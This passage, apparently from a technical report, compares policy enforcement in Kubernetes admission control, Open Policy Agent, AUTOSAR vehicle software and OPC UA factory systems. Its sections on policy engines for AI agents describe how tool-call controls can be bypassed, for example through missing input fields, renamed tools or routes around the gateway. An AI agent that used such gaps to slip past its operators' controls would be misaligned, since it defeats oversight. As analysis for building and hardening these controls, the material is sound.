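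A company's rule about these requests would no longer run. The server warns operators whose filters name the affected requests, but not those who used a wildcard to match everything, because a wildcard doesn't show whether they meant to include these requests. A few maintainers can therefore stop a rule from running in thousands of clusters by deciding which requests reach the checkers.

### Government guidance

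US agencies have built their own rules on these mechanisms but have had trouble keeping up with changes to them. In August 2021, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommended PodSecurityPolicy for enforcing minimum security for pods. Their *Kubernetes Hardening Guidance* (2021) includes a template and a table of recommended settings, and cautions that a pod has to meet only the least restrictive policy available to it. Its pod security chapter does not mention that the Kubernetes project had deprecated PodSecurityPolicy four months earlier. The project pointed out the deprecation in its reply, but said some of the advice would stay useful until operators upgraded.

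A year later, the summary of recommendations in NSA and CISA's *Kubernetes Hardening Guide* (2022), version 1.2, told operators to use "a technical control" but no longer named one. The main text recommends Pod Security Admission, and an appendix includes the old policy, marked as deprecated. The change history lists only two unrelated corrections for version 1.2, so the agencies probably made the switch in version 1.1, in March 2022, after feedback from industry.

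This guidance is advisory, but the US Department of Defense also has a Security Technical Implementation Guide for Kubernetes, which lists required settings and explains how to check each one. An archived edition, reproduced in STIG-A-View's *Kubernetes must have a pod security policy set*, required a PodSecurityPolicy on clusters running Kubernetes versions earlier than 1.25.

A newer rule requires a configuration file for Pod Security Admission and gives a missing file the highest severity. The sample file in STIG-A-View's *Kubernetes must have a Pod Security Admission control file configured* sets the default level to "privileged", which allows everything. An operator who copied it would have the required file, but Pod Security Admission would not restrict any namespace without a label. But the instructions for auditors require the configuration to represent "least privilege", so a careful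 auditor should reject the sample. The same sample appeared in an earlier edition, which Tenable's *CNTR-K8-002011* reproduces.

The 12 February 2026 edition of a third rule, STIG Viewer's *Kubernetes must enable PodSecurity admission controller on static pods and Kubelets* (2026), requires operators to start the API server with `PodSecurity=true`, a switch that turned the feature on while it was new. The Kubernetes list of removed switches shows that this one existed only from version 1.22 to 1.27 and that later versions do not recognize it. According to KEP-5793, an API server will not start if its settings include an unrecognized switch. An operator who followed the rule literally on a current cluster would therefore prevent the API server from starting, while one who left the switch out would fail the audit even though the feature is running.

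The Kubernetes project releases about three versions a year and supports only the latest three, so a rule that names a particular switch can go out of date quickly. The 2022 advice to use "a technical control" will last longer, but it gives an auditor much less to check.

### How many clusters enforce pod security?

In January 2026 the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Kubernetes, reported from its annual survey that 82% of container users run it in production (CNCF, 2026). Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for how many clusters refuse pods under an admission policy. The closest evidence comes from one anonymous company, where Hu and Rahman ran three security testing tools and found 3,442 violations of recommended settings. Recommendations alone therefore seem to have limited effect, but the count covers many kinds of settings and can't be used to estimate a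 rate for clusters in general.

Without such data, vendors' defaults are the best clue to what happens in clusters whose operators never change the settings, and those defaults differ. By default, VMware's Tanzu version of Kubernetes warns about unsafe pods in release 1.25 and enforces pod security from 1.26. RKE2, another distribution, has two ready-made configurations, both shown in its *Default Pod Security Standards*. One enforces "restricted" everywhere except in three system namespaces, and the other enforces "privileged". Dana's request would fail in an ordinary namespace under the first and succeed under the second, although the same software checks it.

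## What changed when Open Policy Agent separated rules from enforcement?

The Kubernetes API server can send a request to an outside checker, but somebody still has to write the checker's logic. A company that builds its rules into each checker, web service and deployment script has to repeat the work every time. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a general-purpose policy engine that can make the decisions for all of them. An application sends OPA a description of an action in JSON, a common text format for structured data. OPA evaluates the description against rules written in a language called Rego and returns a decision, which the application enforces.

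Styra, the company that created OPA, lists the benefits of this separation in *What is Open Policy Agent?* A company can distribute its rules from one place, test them on their own, and change them without rebuilding the application. Security staff can read the rules without reading the application's code. The separation therefore lets people set rules for applications they do not write, though the developers still choose which facts to send to OPA and what to do with the reply.

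### A rule for outgoing email

Suppose a company lets an agent send email only to addresses at example.com. Before each tool call, the agent program sends OPA the tool's name and the recipient's domain. The rule could be:

```rego
package mail

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tool == "send_email"
    input.domain == "example.com"
}
```

`allow` is true only if both conditions inside the braces are true. Otherwise the `default` line makes it false. If the agent writes to a colleague at example.com, OPA returns true and the agent program sends the message. If the recipient is at rival.com, OPA returns false and the agent program should refuse.

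The company could instead have written a rule that forbids outside mail, and had the agent program send everything that the rule does not deny:

```rego
default deny := false

deny if {
    input.tool == "send_email"
    input.domain != "example.com"
}
```

The two versions treat both of those emails the same way. They differ when the agent program leaves out the domain.

| Input | With the `allow` rule | With the `deny` rule |
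|---|---|---|
| `{"tool": "send_email", "domain": "example.com"}` | Sent | Sent |
| `{"tool": "send_email", "domain": "rival.com"}` | Refused | Refused |
| `{"tool": "send_email"}` | Refused | Sent |

According to Open Policy Agent (OPA)'s documentation, a reference to a missing field is "undefined", which is different from false. A rule takes effect only if all its conditions are defined and true. If the domain is missing, neither the rule that would allow the email nor the rule that would deny it takes effect, and OPA reports no error.

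Even `default allow := false` does not guarantee safety. An example in the same documentation begins with that line, then allows a set of servers if it finds no violations. One kind of violation is a server whose list of protocols includes Telnet, an old and insecure way to log in remotely. If the input omits the list, OPA finds no violation and returns true. It would also return true for an empty input. Such a rule also has to require that the fields it checks are present.

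Besides the request itself, OPA can use data that operators load, such as a list of employees, and data that a rule fetches from a web address. But a Rego rule can't take into account that an agent has read a customer file unless the request or one of these other sources includes that fact.

OPA also can't make an application obey its decisions. *Open Policy Agent Deep Dive*, a set of slides by Hinrichs and Sandall, two of OPA's creators, shows a decision arriving in an ordinary web response with the status "200 OK". That status means only that OPA answered, and the decision is in a separate `result` field. If a developer checked only the status, the application would let every refused action proceed. If an application never contacts OPA, the rules have no effect on it.

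### Gatekeeper

Gatekeeper, the OPA project's Kubernetes tool, fills this gap by running as an admission webhook. The API server rejects any request Gatekeeper refuses, so the developer who made it cannot ignore the decision. However, Gatekeeper's standard installation fails open, meaning the API server lets requests through unchecked when it can't reach Gatekeeper.

Gatekeeper also divides each rule into a template, which contains the logic, and a constraint, which sets where the rule applies and fills in the details. For example, one template might require container images to come from approved sources. Each team could then list different sources in its own constraint without writing any Rego.

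This made it practical to share rules. The project maintains a library of templates, including replacements for the controls in PodSecurityPolicy. Its template against privileged containers also checks init and ephemeral containers, which the short CEL rule in the previous section missed. A company that uses the library benefits from that work but also inherits the maintainers' decisions about what counts as a violation.

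Gatekeeper's audit function regularly checks objects already in the cluster. It can report privileged containers that started before a company banned them, but it does not stop them. An operator can also see what a constraint would refuse by putting it in dry-run mode, which PodSecurityPolicy lacked.

### Kyverno, Cedar and CEL

Rego was inspired by Datalog, the rule language that FORGE uses, and extends it to nested documents such as JSON, according to Oso's *What is OPA (Open Policy Agent)?*. A Rego rule can search several lists and combine the results, such as to find every server with a port on a public network. Kyverno, Cedar and CEL make different compromises between what a rule can express and how easily people can analyze it.

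| | What rules can express | How people can analyze them | Where they run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPA (Rego) | Searches and calculations over any JSON; the result can be any JSON value | Tests on sample inputs, and tools that find common mistakes | On a separate server or inside an application |
| Kyverno | Checks and edits of Kubernetes objects, and creation of new ones | Tests on sample objects | Mainly as a webhook in a Kubernetes cluster |
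| Cedar | Whether a user or program may perform an action on a resource, given some context; the result is allow or deny | Checks against a declared list of fields, and comparison of policies over all possible requests | Inside an application or a cloud service |
| CEL | One expression over the fields that the surrounding program supplies | Type checks, and a guarantee that evaluation ends | Inside the surrounding program, such as the Kubernetes API server |

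Cedar's main advantage is that tools can compare its policies. Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* includes a Cedar rule that lets users with the `refund-agent` role use the `process_refund` tool for amounts under 200. If someone raises the limit to 500, a Cedar analysis tool can check every possible request and show that a refund of 300, for example, is newly allowed. With Rego, the company would normally run sample requests through both versions, and if no sample fell between 200 and 500, the tests would show no difference. Rego is too general for any tool to determine, for every pair of policies, whether one allows requests that the other doesn't.

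Cedar's developers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) have also verified the language's specification in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. InfoQ's *Cedar Joins CNCF as a Sandbox Project* (2026) reports that they test the working code against that specification with random inputs. These checks give good reason to trust that the engine evaluates a policy correctly, but they can't show that 200 was the right limit or that the application reported the right amount.

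Kyverno goes further than Cedar in collecting facts for itself, because its policies can call outside services. An attacker who can write a policy might use these calls to make Kyverno contact an internal address that the attacker can't reach directly. According to CNCF's *Announcing Kyverno release 1.18* (2026), version 1.18 blocks the most dangerous addresses by default, including the metadata services from which cloud machines can obtain credentials. It also disables calls to outside services in policies limited to one namespace until an administrator enables them.

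### From Styra to Apple

OPA's first commit dates from 28 December 2015, when the project belonged to Styra. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) accepted OPA as an early-stage project on 29 March 2018. CNCF's *OPA sandbox proposal* lists the initial committers as Torin Sandall and Tim Hinrichs of Styra and Tristan Swadell of Google. OPA moved to the foundation's middle level on 2 April 2019 and graduated to the top level on 4 February 2021. To graduate, it had to complete security audits and define its own governance, according to CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces Open Policy Agent Graduation* (2021).

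On 20 August 2025, Open Policy Agent (2025) announced that its creators and many of their Styra colleagues had joined Apple, which uses OPA to control access to its cloud services. Apple did not acquire Styra or its assets, according to Cloud Native Now's *Apple Buys Styra Brains, OPA Remains Open*. The project's license and governance stayed the same, and Styra's commercial version of OPA began moving into the open project.

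The balance between companies on CNCF's list of OPA maintainers changed little. Before the move, Styra employed six of the eleven maintainers, Microsoft four and Google one. Afterwards the list had the same eleven people, with Apple in Styra's place, so one company still employed a majority. Maintenance of the engine itself may be more concentrated, because the Google and Microsoft staff have worked mainly on Gatekeeper and its library.

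Development has continued. The creators promised to keep releasing a version every month, and the project went from version 1.9 in September 2025 to 1.18 by about July 2026, which fits that schedule. Version 1.9 included features from Styra's commercial product.

When OPA's maintainers change the engine, they can affect rules that nobody has edited. Around March 2026, they reversed a change to the part of OPA that selects which rules to evaluate because it had caused unexpected lookup failures, according to NewReleases' *github open-policy-agent/opa v1.14.1*. The maintainers can also change the language. Version 1.0, at the end of 2024, made the keywords `if` and `contains` mandatory, so companies had to update older rules or turn on a compatibility mode. Anyone may copy the code to keep the old behavior, but they would have to maintain the copy.

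### Policy engines for agents

By 2026, cloud providers and other companies were putting policy engines in front of agents' tools. In *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025), AWS introduced Cedar rules for its AgentCore gateway, a server that can forward or refuse messages between agents and tools. The feature became generally available in March 2026 and refuses any tool call that no rule permits, according to Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026). An agent that can reach a payment service without going through the gateway can still issue a refund of 1,000.

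A tool call suits Cedar well because it already has a user, an action and arguments. If a company needs a check that Cedar can't express, AWS lets it run its own code before or after each call, as HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes. However, Cedar's tools can't analyze that code.

In April 2026, OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source sandbox for agents, used OPA to check network requests, according to *NVIDIA OpenShell and Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026). By November, NVIDIA was adopting Cedar. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives the ability to compare policies as one reason. If an agent asked for wider permissions in the middle of a task, a tool could use such a comparison to show exactly what the change would allow. Another reason is that Cedar could eventually support rules about the order of events.

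AWS has already released Dogwood, a language for such rules, and uses it in a sandbox named Strands Box. Zorz (2026) reports in *Strands Box* that the sandbox records shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic in one shared history. A rule can block web requests after an agent reads a file of customer data, whether a shell command or a Python script read it. It can also limit payments to $100 a day. But if an operator grants the agent direct access to a folder, the operating system handles reads there and they never enter the history. The rule about customer data would then fail for the same reason as the email rule with a missing domain.

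### Can one rule serve several agents?

Agent products give their tools different names, so a company may not be able to write a rule once and use it in all of them. Suppose a second agent calls its email tool `mail_send` and puts the address in a field called `to`. OPA would refuse all of this agent's email under the `allow` rule above, even messages to colleagues, and would let all of it through under the `deny` rule, even messages to rival.com.

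Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author works for the security vendor Zenity, describes software from a company called Sondera that translates the tool names used by Claude, Cursor, Copilot and Gemini into common types. Cedar rules can then refer to these types, so the same rule about running commands can apply to all four products.

This supports the claim only if the translation is complete. If the translation covered Claude Code's Bash tool but not its PowerShell tool, a rule against dangerous commands would miss those run in PowerShell, even though it appears to cover every command. Someone has to update the translation whenever a product adds or renames a tool, and a mistake in the translation has the same effect as a mistake in the rule.

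Translation also can't supply a fact that a product leaves out or make the product accept an answer it doesn't support. A rule that refers doubtful emails to a person won't work in a product that can only allow or deny. A portable rule can also be a poor one. The newsletter's example forbids commands that contain `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, but `rm -fr` does the same thing and would pass in all four products.

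Google has tried a different approach, in which a language model judges each proposed tool call against rules in plain language. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a rule that allows unreleased financial results to go only to company addresses. Such a rule doesn't mention any tool or field, so it may be easier to reuse. However, Google warns that the model's verdicts may vary and recommends a trial period before enforcing them. The model also needs the relevant facts, so if a rule depends on the date when the results become public, someone has to include that date in the agent's instructions.

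## How does AUTOSAR shape what can be enforced inside a car?

Kubernetes and OPA let an operator change a rule at any time, but engineers settle most of the rules in a car before it leaves the factory. Many of these engineers work from AUTOSAR (AUTomotive Open System ARchitecture), a set of specifications for the software in a car's control units, the small computers that run functions such as the brakes, engine and doors. The specifications define how programs on these units exchange data and which faults the surrounding software can detect. The partnership that writes them, also called AUTOSAR, says in its FAQ that its work covers every part of the car except infotainment.

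BMW, Bosch, Continental, DaimlerChrysler and Volkswagen began talks in August 2002, and Siemens VDO joined soon afterwards. They announced the AUTOSAR partnership on 25 September 2003 (The Auto Channel, *Automotive industry to establish new open standard for electronic architecture*, 2003). Until then, companies had mostly developed software around particular hardware, which made it hard to move a function to another control unit or reuse it in another car. AUTOSAR began, in Lessig's terms, as a coordinating standard, with common interfaces that let companies share the basic software and compete on the functions that drivers notice.

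### A brake request

AUTOSAR's Classic Platform is for small control units that must respond within strict time limits. Suppose an emergency-braking program on the camera's control unit wants the brakes to slow the car by 6 m/s², which is hard braking. The request could travel like this:

1. The program writes the value to a port, which is a connection point that its developers declared in advance.
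2. The Runtime Environment, the layer between programs and the basic software, picks up the value. If the brake program ran on the same unit, it would deliver the value directly.
3. The basic software packs the value into a message and adds an authentication code.
4. The message crosses the car's internal network to the brake unit.
5. The basic software there checks the code and unpacks the value.
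6. The brake unit's own Runtime Environment delivers the value to the brake program, which decides how to respond.

The developers of the braking program don't need to know which control unit it runs on. They design as if all programs shared one "virtual functional bus", and tools then generate a Runtime Environment for each control unit. According to MathWorks' *Comparison of AUTOSAR Classic and Adaptive Platforms*, engineers typically write this software for one type of vehicle, and it does not change during the vehicle's lifetime.

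In AUTOSAR, the connections between programs' ports act as rules. If nobody connected the radio program's ports to the brakes, the program can't send a brake request through the Runtime Environment. No policy engine checks each request while the car is driving, so these rules can depend on speed or weather only if a program checks those itself.

### What the checks detect and what they miss

| Check | What it detects | What it can do | What it misses |
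|---|---|---|---|
| Memory protection | A program writing to memory that belongs to another | Stop the program or restart the control unit | A wrong value in the program's own memory |
| Timing protection | A task that uses too much processor time or starts too often | Stop the task or restart the unit | A wrong result from a task that keeps to its limits |
| Watchdog Manager | A program that hangs, runs late or does its steps in the wrong order | Report the fault or have the hardware reset the unit | A wrong calculation done on time and in the right order |
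| End-to-end protection | Damaged, lost, repeated or late data | Report the fault to the receiving program | A forged message with a correct checksum |
| SecOC (Secure Onboard Communication) | A forged or altered message and, in most setups, a replayed one | Discard the message | A false message from a unit that has the key |
| Intrusion detection manager | Security events that other software reports | Filter, store and forward the reports | An attack that no other software notices |

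The operating system provides the first two checks. They apply fully only to programs that engineers have not marked as trusted, since trusted programs can run with the protections off. AUTOSAR also decides which responses to a fault are available. The 2024 release removed the option to restart a single application, according to the change history in the *Specification of Operating System* (2025).

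The Watchdog Manager relies on checkpoints that developers place in a program. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Watchdog Manager* (2023) defines three kinds of supervision. Alive supervision counts how often a program reaches a checkpoint, deadline supervision measures the time between two checkpoints, and logical supervision checks whether the program reaches checkpoints in the permitted order. After a reset, software can find out which program caused it. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Watchdog Manager* (2019) dates this function to 2013.

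For end-to-end protection, the sender attaches a checksum and a counter to the data. These let the receiving program detect errors, but it has to handle them itself. For example, a brake program might use the last good value after one damaged message, and switch off emergency braking and warn the driver after several. The checksum involves no secret, so an attacker who knows the method can calculate a correct one.

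These checks can't establish whether the car should brake. If the camera mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, the request for 6 m/s² still arrives intact, on time and with a valid code. AUTOSAR's *Classic Platform Release Overview* (2025) describes a function called COMHandler, introduced in the November 2025 release, which can also check whether a value lies within a set range. It could catch an impossible request for 60 m/s², but the mistaken request for 6 m/s² would still pass.

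### Authenticated messages

SecOC, described in AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024), is the nearest equivalent to an admission check because it can reject a message. The camera unit uses a secret key to calculate a code from the request, an identifier and a freshness value, which is a counter or a timestamp. The brake unit usually has the same key and repeats the calculation. If an attacker has changed the request, the codes don't match. They also don't match if the attacker resends an earlier request, because the freshness value has changed.

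Some car networks have little room in each message, so the sender may transmit only part of the authentication code. AUTOSAR offers three ready-made profiles, two that send 24 bits of the code and one that sends 28. The specification notes that NIST, the US standards institute, generally considers 64 bits or more sufficient against guessing.

A random 24-bit code has a 1 in 2²⁴ (about 1 in 17 million) chance of being right. If an attacker could send 100 forged brake requests a second, and the unit checked each one once, one would succeed after 47 hours on average. With 28 bits it would take about 31 days, and with 64 bits nearly 6 billion years. Each success would get only one message through, so a short code may be acceptable where one false message does little harm. Engineers can set a different length for each kind of message, and AUTOSAR says a security expert should judge the choice.

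One of the 24-bit profiles has no freshness value, so a recorded message would pass authentication when replayed. AUTOSAR permits this profile only where the units have no synchronized freshness value.

Lost messages can leave the two units with different counters. The brake unit therefore retries with the next valid value, up to a limit the engineers choose, and then discards the message. Failing closed in this way is not always safe in a car. If the two units' keys no longer matched after a repair, the brake unit would discard a genuine emergency request and the car would not brake automatically.

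AUTOSAR also provides an override that accepts messages that have failed the check, but the specification describes the override's setting in two conflicting ways. In the main text, "true" makes the override available, while in the list of settings, "false" makes the unit accept messages without checking them. The second description probably belongs to a different setting, but if software were built from it, an engineer who chose "false" to rule out the override could turn off the check instead.

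SecOC also has limits that configuration can't remove. Because the sender and all the receivers usually share one key, an attacker who takes over any of them can forge messages from the others. SecOC doesn't hide the contents of messages. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication* (2024) adds that the module is not designed for LIN, a simple low-cost network, or MOST, a multimedia network.

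If engineers configure SecOC to report failures, the intrusion detection manager can collect them and the car can pass them to the manufacturer. The manager doesn't block anything itself, but millions of wrong codes in two days should be easy to notice.

### Permissions and updates on the Adaptive Platform

Automated driving needs more powerful computers and software that manufacturers can change after the sale. AUTOSAR released the Adaptive Platform for this purpose in March 2017. It runs on Linux and similar operating systems, and its programs can find and use each other's services while the car is running. Because not every connection is fixed in advance, as it is in the Classic Platform, the Adaptive Platform needs to check permissions at runtime.

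The first two releases had no such check. AUTOSAR added identity and access management later, according to the change history in its *Explanation of Adaptive Platform Design* (2019). An engineer can now let the emergency-braking program use the brake service and refuse the navigation program. The permission only sets which program may use which service, so a limit on how hard the car may brake still has to be in the brake program. A program that got onto the network through a flaw in Linux would bypass the permissions.

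*SECURE BY DESIGN*, a 2025 SAE paper, describes the protections for over-the-air updates. The car checks who issued the update and whether anyone has altered it, and can return to the earlier version if something goes wrong. A faulty update that the manufacturer has properly signed will still pass the first two checks.

### ISO 26262 and UN Regulations 155 and 156

Three sets of official rules bear on these mechanisms. The two UN regulations do not mention AUTOSAR, and ISO 26262 does not require it.

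ISO 26262 is a voluntary international standard for preventing dangerous failures of a car's electronics, though carmakers commonly require it in contracts. It rates functions from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most demanding level. When programs with different ratings share a control unit, the company has to show that a fault in one can't disturb a more critical one. The standard covers interference through memory, timing and exchanged data, and AUTOSAR has a check for each. A company could also put the critical program on a separate chip and argue that no interference is possible.

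UN Regulation 155 is binding in the countries that apply it, and in the European Union it has covered all new cars since July 2024. An approval authority examines how the manufacturer manages cybersecurity and whether the vehicle type is adequately protected. An annex lists threats and countermeasures, including verifying the authenticity and integrity of messages the vehicle receives to guard against forgeries. SecOC is one way to do this, and MACsec, which protects Ethernet connections, is another. Manufacturers must also be able to detect and investigate attacks, which the intrusion detection manager supports.

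UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect software updates against tampering. If an update fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The Adaptive Platform's signature checks and rollback can help meet these requirements.

Because these rules specify results, they don't become outdated when AUTOSAR renames a setting, the way the Pentagon's rule for Kubernetes did. They also leave important details to others, so a consortium's default can partly serve as a legal standard. Regulation 155, for example, does not set the length of an authentication code. A carmaker that adopts an AUTOSAR profile unchanged gets 24 or 28 bits and then has to convince the authority that this is enough.

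### Who can change the specification

AUTOSAR has nine Core Partners: BMW, Bosch, Continental, Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz, Stellantis, Toyota and Volkswagen. They set the strategy and roadmap, according to AUTOSAR's *Core Partner*, and AUTOSAR's FAQ describes their decisions as based on unanimity, so any one of them can presumably block a change. Other companies can influence the text by joining at a suitable level. AUTOSAR's *We offer a worldwide network of 350+ partners with leading experts* lists these terms:

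| Membership | Annual fee | Staff contributed | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium Partner Plus | €90,000 | 6 full-time | Lead technical work |
| Premium Partner | €31,000 | 1.5 | Design and use the standards |
| Development Partner (small companies) | €10,000 | 0.5 | Design and use the standards |
| Associate Partner | €21,000 | None | Use the standards |
| Associate Partner Light | Free | None | Use selected standards |

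Premium and Development Partners can pay a further fee instead of lending staff. Companies need a license to use the specifications commercially, and AUTOSAR tells those that want to exploit its work to become partners, according to its FAQ.

The free membership covers a short list of protocols, including end-to-end protection, SecOC and intrusion detection, so a start-up can sell a device that exchanges protected messages with AUTOSAR units. The list in the excerpted AUTOSAR agreement omits the operating system and the Watchdog Manager.

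AUTOSAR publishes a release every November, but a new check may take years to reach cars. According to Siemens, which sells AUTOSAR tools, most carmakers choose one release for each generation of a car's electronics and add their own changes. Carmakers also decide which optional checks to turn on.

### Shared code and open-source alternatives

The Classic Platform's operating system specification is 410 pages long and its SecOC specification is 195, and each supplier of basic software has to turn such documents into working code. AUTOSAR's *Common Adaptive Platform Implementation* acknowledges the complaint that developers spend too much time on software that doesn't distinguish one car from another. In June 2026, Yu Peng, a manager at the Chinese carmaker XPENG, similarly complained that foundational software moves too slowly, while the software above it changes within weeks (reported in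 Larkin, 2026, *iSOFT Contributes Intelligent Driving OS as AUTOSAR CAPI Global Code Baseline*).

In response, AUTOSAR is providing source code for the Adaptive Platform as well as specifications. The Chinese company iSOFT contributed its operating system as the starting point, and AUTOSAR plans quarterly releases. Common code could settle ambiguities like the one in SecOC's override, because companies would no longer interpret the text separately, but any mistake in the code would affect all of them.

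Some carmakers are building their own platforms. Volkswagen plans to launch its first car with a new zonal architecture in 2027, according to *Volkswagen selects NXP for SDV microcontrollers* (Vimal, 2026). In a zonal architecture, control units serve an area of the car. Mercedes-Benz has MB.OS and Toyota has Arene. All three are still AUTOSAR Core Partners, and a carmaker's own platform can use AUTOSAR on some of its control units.

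Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source platform for vehicle software, could give carmakers an alternative to parts of the Adaptive Platform. The Eclipse Foundation announced version 0.9 on 9 September 2026 and has been aiming to release version 1.0 the same year. The German carmakers' association, VDA, expects vehicles that use S-CORE to reach the market by 2030 (*Automotive innovation through open collaboration*, 2026).

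Companies can change S-CORE's code without a Core Partner's agreement, but the need for safety evidence limits how freely they can use a changed version. According to aeemobility's *Eclipse S-CORE v0.8 Released*, every module in version 1.0 must have documented requirements, a verified architecture and traceable safety records. A carmaker that rewrites a module would have to show again that the module is safe, which may cost more than an AUTOSAR membership.

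## What does OPC UA let factories enforce, and do they use it?

OPC UA (Open Platform Communications Unified Architecture) connects industrial machines to the software that supervises them. For example, a control-room program can act as a client and connect to an oven's controller, the server, to read or change the temperature. Factory operators have to set many of the rules for their machines after the machines arrive. OPC UA can check who is asking for a change and whether they are allowed to make it, but many operators leave these checks off, and some products make them hard to use.

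The earlier OPC standards, now called OPC Classic, relied on COM, a Microsoft technology that lets Windows programs call each other. *OPC UA Exposure Snapshot* (Pinto) explains that OPC UA also works on other operating systems and has a much stronger security model. *Security Analysis of Vendor Implementations of the OPC UA Protocol* (Erba, Müller and Tippenhauer, 2021) dates the first OPC UA specification to 2006. Factories could move to OPC UA gradually. *A.4.5 Write data* (OPC Foundation) describes a proxy that forwards commands from older Windows programs to an OPC UA server and translates the replies, including refusals.

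### Changing an oven's temperature

Suppose an operator called Maria wants to raise an oven's set point, the temperature its controller tries to hold, from 180 to 200 °C. Under the security model of the OPC Foundation, the industry group that publishes the standard, the request goes through these steps:

1. Maria's program asks the oven's server for its endpoints, which are the addresses and security settings it offers. The server answers anyone, and the program picks an endpoint.
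2. The program and the server open a secure channel. Each sends a certificate, a file that identifies it, and checks whether it trusts the other's. They then agree on keys to protect later messages.
3. The program opens a session, in which Maria identifies herself with a password, a personal certificate or a token from another service. Some servers also accept anonymous users.
4. The server gives the session one or more roles, such as Operator or Observer, and looks up what those roles may do with the set point.
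5. The program sends a write request with the set point's identifier and the value 200. The server makes the change or returns an error.
6. If the server supports auditing, it issues an audit event that records the change.

A role can depend on the program as well as the person. In one OPC Foundation example, Joe and Ann receive a role only when they connect from a particular operator station. A company could therefore let Maria change the set point from the control room but not from a laptop. It can also set permissions for a whole group of items and override them for a single item, as the OPC Foundation's *5.2.9 RolePermissions* describes.

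The server can refuse the write because Maria lacks permission, because nobody may write to that item, or because the value is out of range. OPC Foundation's *5.11.4 Write* lists these replies among others, but none that refers the request to a supervisor. As in AUTOSAR, a permission can't set a limit such as 220 °C, so whoever programs the server has to build in that limit and any rule that depends on whether the oven door is closed.

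A write can also succeed only in part. If Maria's program raises the temperature and speeds up the conveyor in one request, the server may accept the new temperature and refuse the new speed. The program then has to restore the old temperature itself. The server should return a special code if it passes a value to another system and can't confirm that the oven received it.

The audit event identifies the item and gives the old and new values, here 180 and 200, though a server that doesn't know the old value may leave it empty (OPC Foundation's *6.4.25 AuditWriteUpdateEventType*). It also includes the number of the matching entry in the client's log, so an investigator can compare the two records. The standard leaves storing and protecting these records to other software.

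### Named functions instead of memory addresses

Maria's permission can refer to the set point because an OPC UA server presents a machine as a collection of named items, called nodes, such as `Oven1.TemperatureSetPoint`. Modbus, an industrial protocol from 1979, identifies a value only by its place in the controller's memory, so a command to change the set point might be "write 200 to register 17".

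A firewall could block writes to register 17, but whoever sets the rule would have to know that the register holds the temperature on this oven, since it might hold the conveyor speed on another model. Modbus also has no built-in way to identify the user, so the firewall could not tell Maria from a colleague at the same computer.

Different makers may still give the same function different names. Industry groups therefore write companion specifications, which define common nodes for one kind of machine. If two ovens follow the same specification, a company can use the same permission for both.

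If the oven's controller also accepts Modbus commands, they bypass these permissions.

### Security modes and trust lists

Each endpoint uses one of three security modes. For the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, vom Dorp, Merschjohann and colleagues (2022), in *OPC UA Security Analysis*, assessed what each mode protects against. For Maria's request, the main differences are:

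| Mode | Can an eavesdropper read the new temperature? | Can an attacker on the network change it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Sign | Yes | No |
| SignAndEncrypt | No | No |

The last two rows assume strong algorithms and proper certificate checks. No mode fully prevents an attacker from overloading the server with messages.

Each application checks certificates against a trust list of those it accepts. Without this list, Maria's program could open an encrypted channel to an impostor's server and send it her password, which the impostor could decrypt because it would hold the key.

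OPC UA also has a publish-subscribe form, in which a group of devices can share one key. The OPC Foundation gives the example of a controller that sends data to three operator screens. An attacker who takes over one screen could send false data that the other two would accept as the controller's. Shared keys in AUTOSAR's SecOC have a similar weakness. The factory could give each screen its own group, but it would then have more keys to manage.

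### What the standard requires and what operators must do

OPC UA gained authority through standards bodies and industrial policy. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the security model as a technical report in February 2010 (IEC's *OPC Unified Architecture* (2010)) and released a new edition this year (IEC's *OPC unified architecture* (2026)). The part on roles became an IEC standard in August 2025 (IEC's *OPC unified architecture* (2025)). Platform Industrie 4.0, which coordinates Germany's program for digitally connected manufacturing, chose OPC UA as one of its first protocols. OPC UA is also the reference protocol in the program's architecture model, which Erba and colleagues connect with France and Italy as well as Germany.

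This support gives manufacturers a reason to offer OPC UA, but it doesn't make factories use its protections. The OPC Foundation certifies products against profiles, which are lists of functions a product must have. According to its security model, the profiles "do not impose requirements on how the products are used". The work divides roughly as follows:

| Protection | What the standard asks of products | What the operator has to do |
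|---|---|---|
| Signing and encryption | Support the algorithms in the product's profile | Choose a mode and stop using outdated algorithms |
| Certificate check | Compare certificates with a trust list | Fill the list and replace old certificates |
| User identity | Accept passwords, certificates or tokens | Create accounts and refuse anonymous users |
| Roles | Optional | Assign roles and permissions, if the product has them |
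| Auditing | Report every write, if the server supports auditing | Turn it on and store the records |

The current text also requires products to disable the "None" profile by default (OPC Foundation's *4.8 Security Mode settings*). An operator can still enable it, and products built to older versions may behave differently. Some products let the operator set a minimum security mode or algorithm. In Siemens's WinCC OA, for example, two settings make the server refuse any client that asks for a weaker one (WinCC OA's *Security Settings*).

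Many products also lack certification. In the BSI study's survey of 138 people, mostly developers and product managers, over 60% said their product had no official certification. Only a quarter of the products supported OPC UA's roles, although an average of just 21 people answered each question in that group. A company using one of the other products would have to rely on the maker's own permission system, if there is one.

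### Servers on the public internet

In *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA*, Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues (2020) measured how operators had configured publicly reachable servers. Every week from 9 February to 30 August 2020, they scanned the internet's IPv4 addresses on OPC UA's standard port and recorded the security settings each server offered. Where a server accepted anonymous users, they also listed its nodes and the access rights on them, but never changed a value or ran a function.

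The last scan found 1,114 servers, not counting those that only direct clients to other servers. The categories below overlap.

| What the server offered | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only mode None | 270 | 24% |
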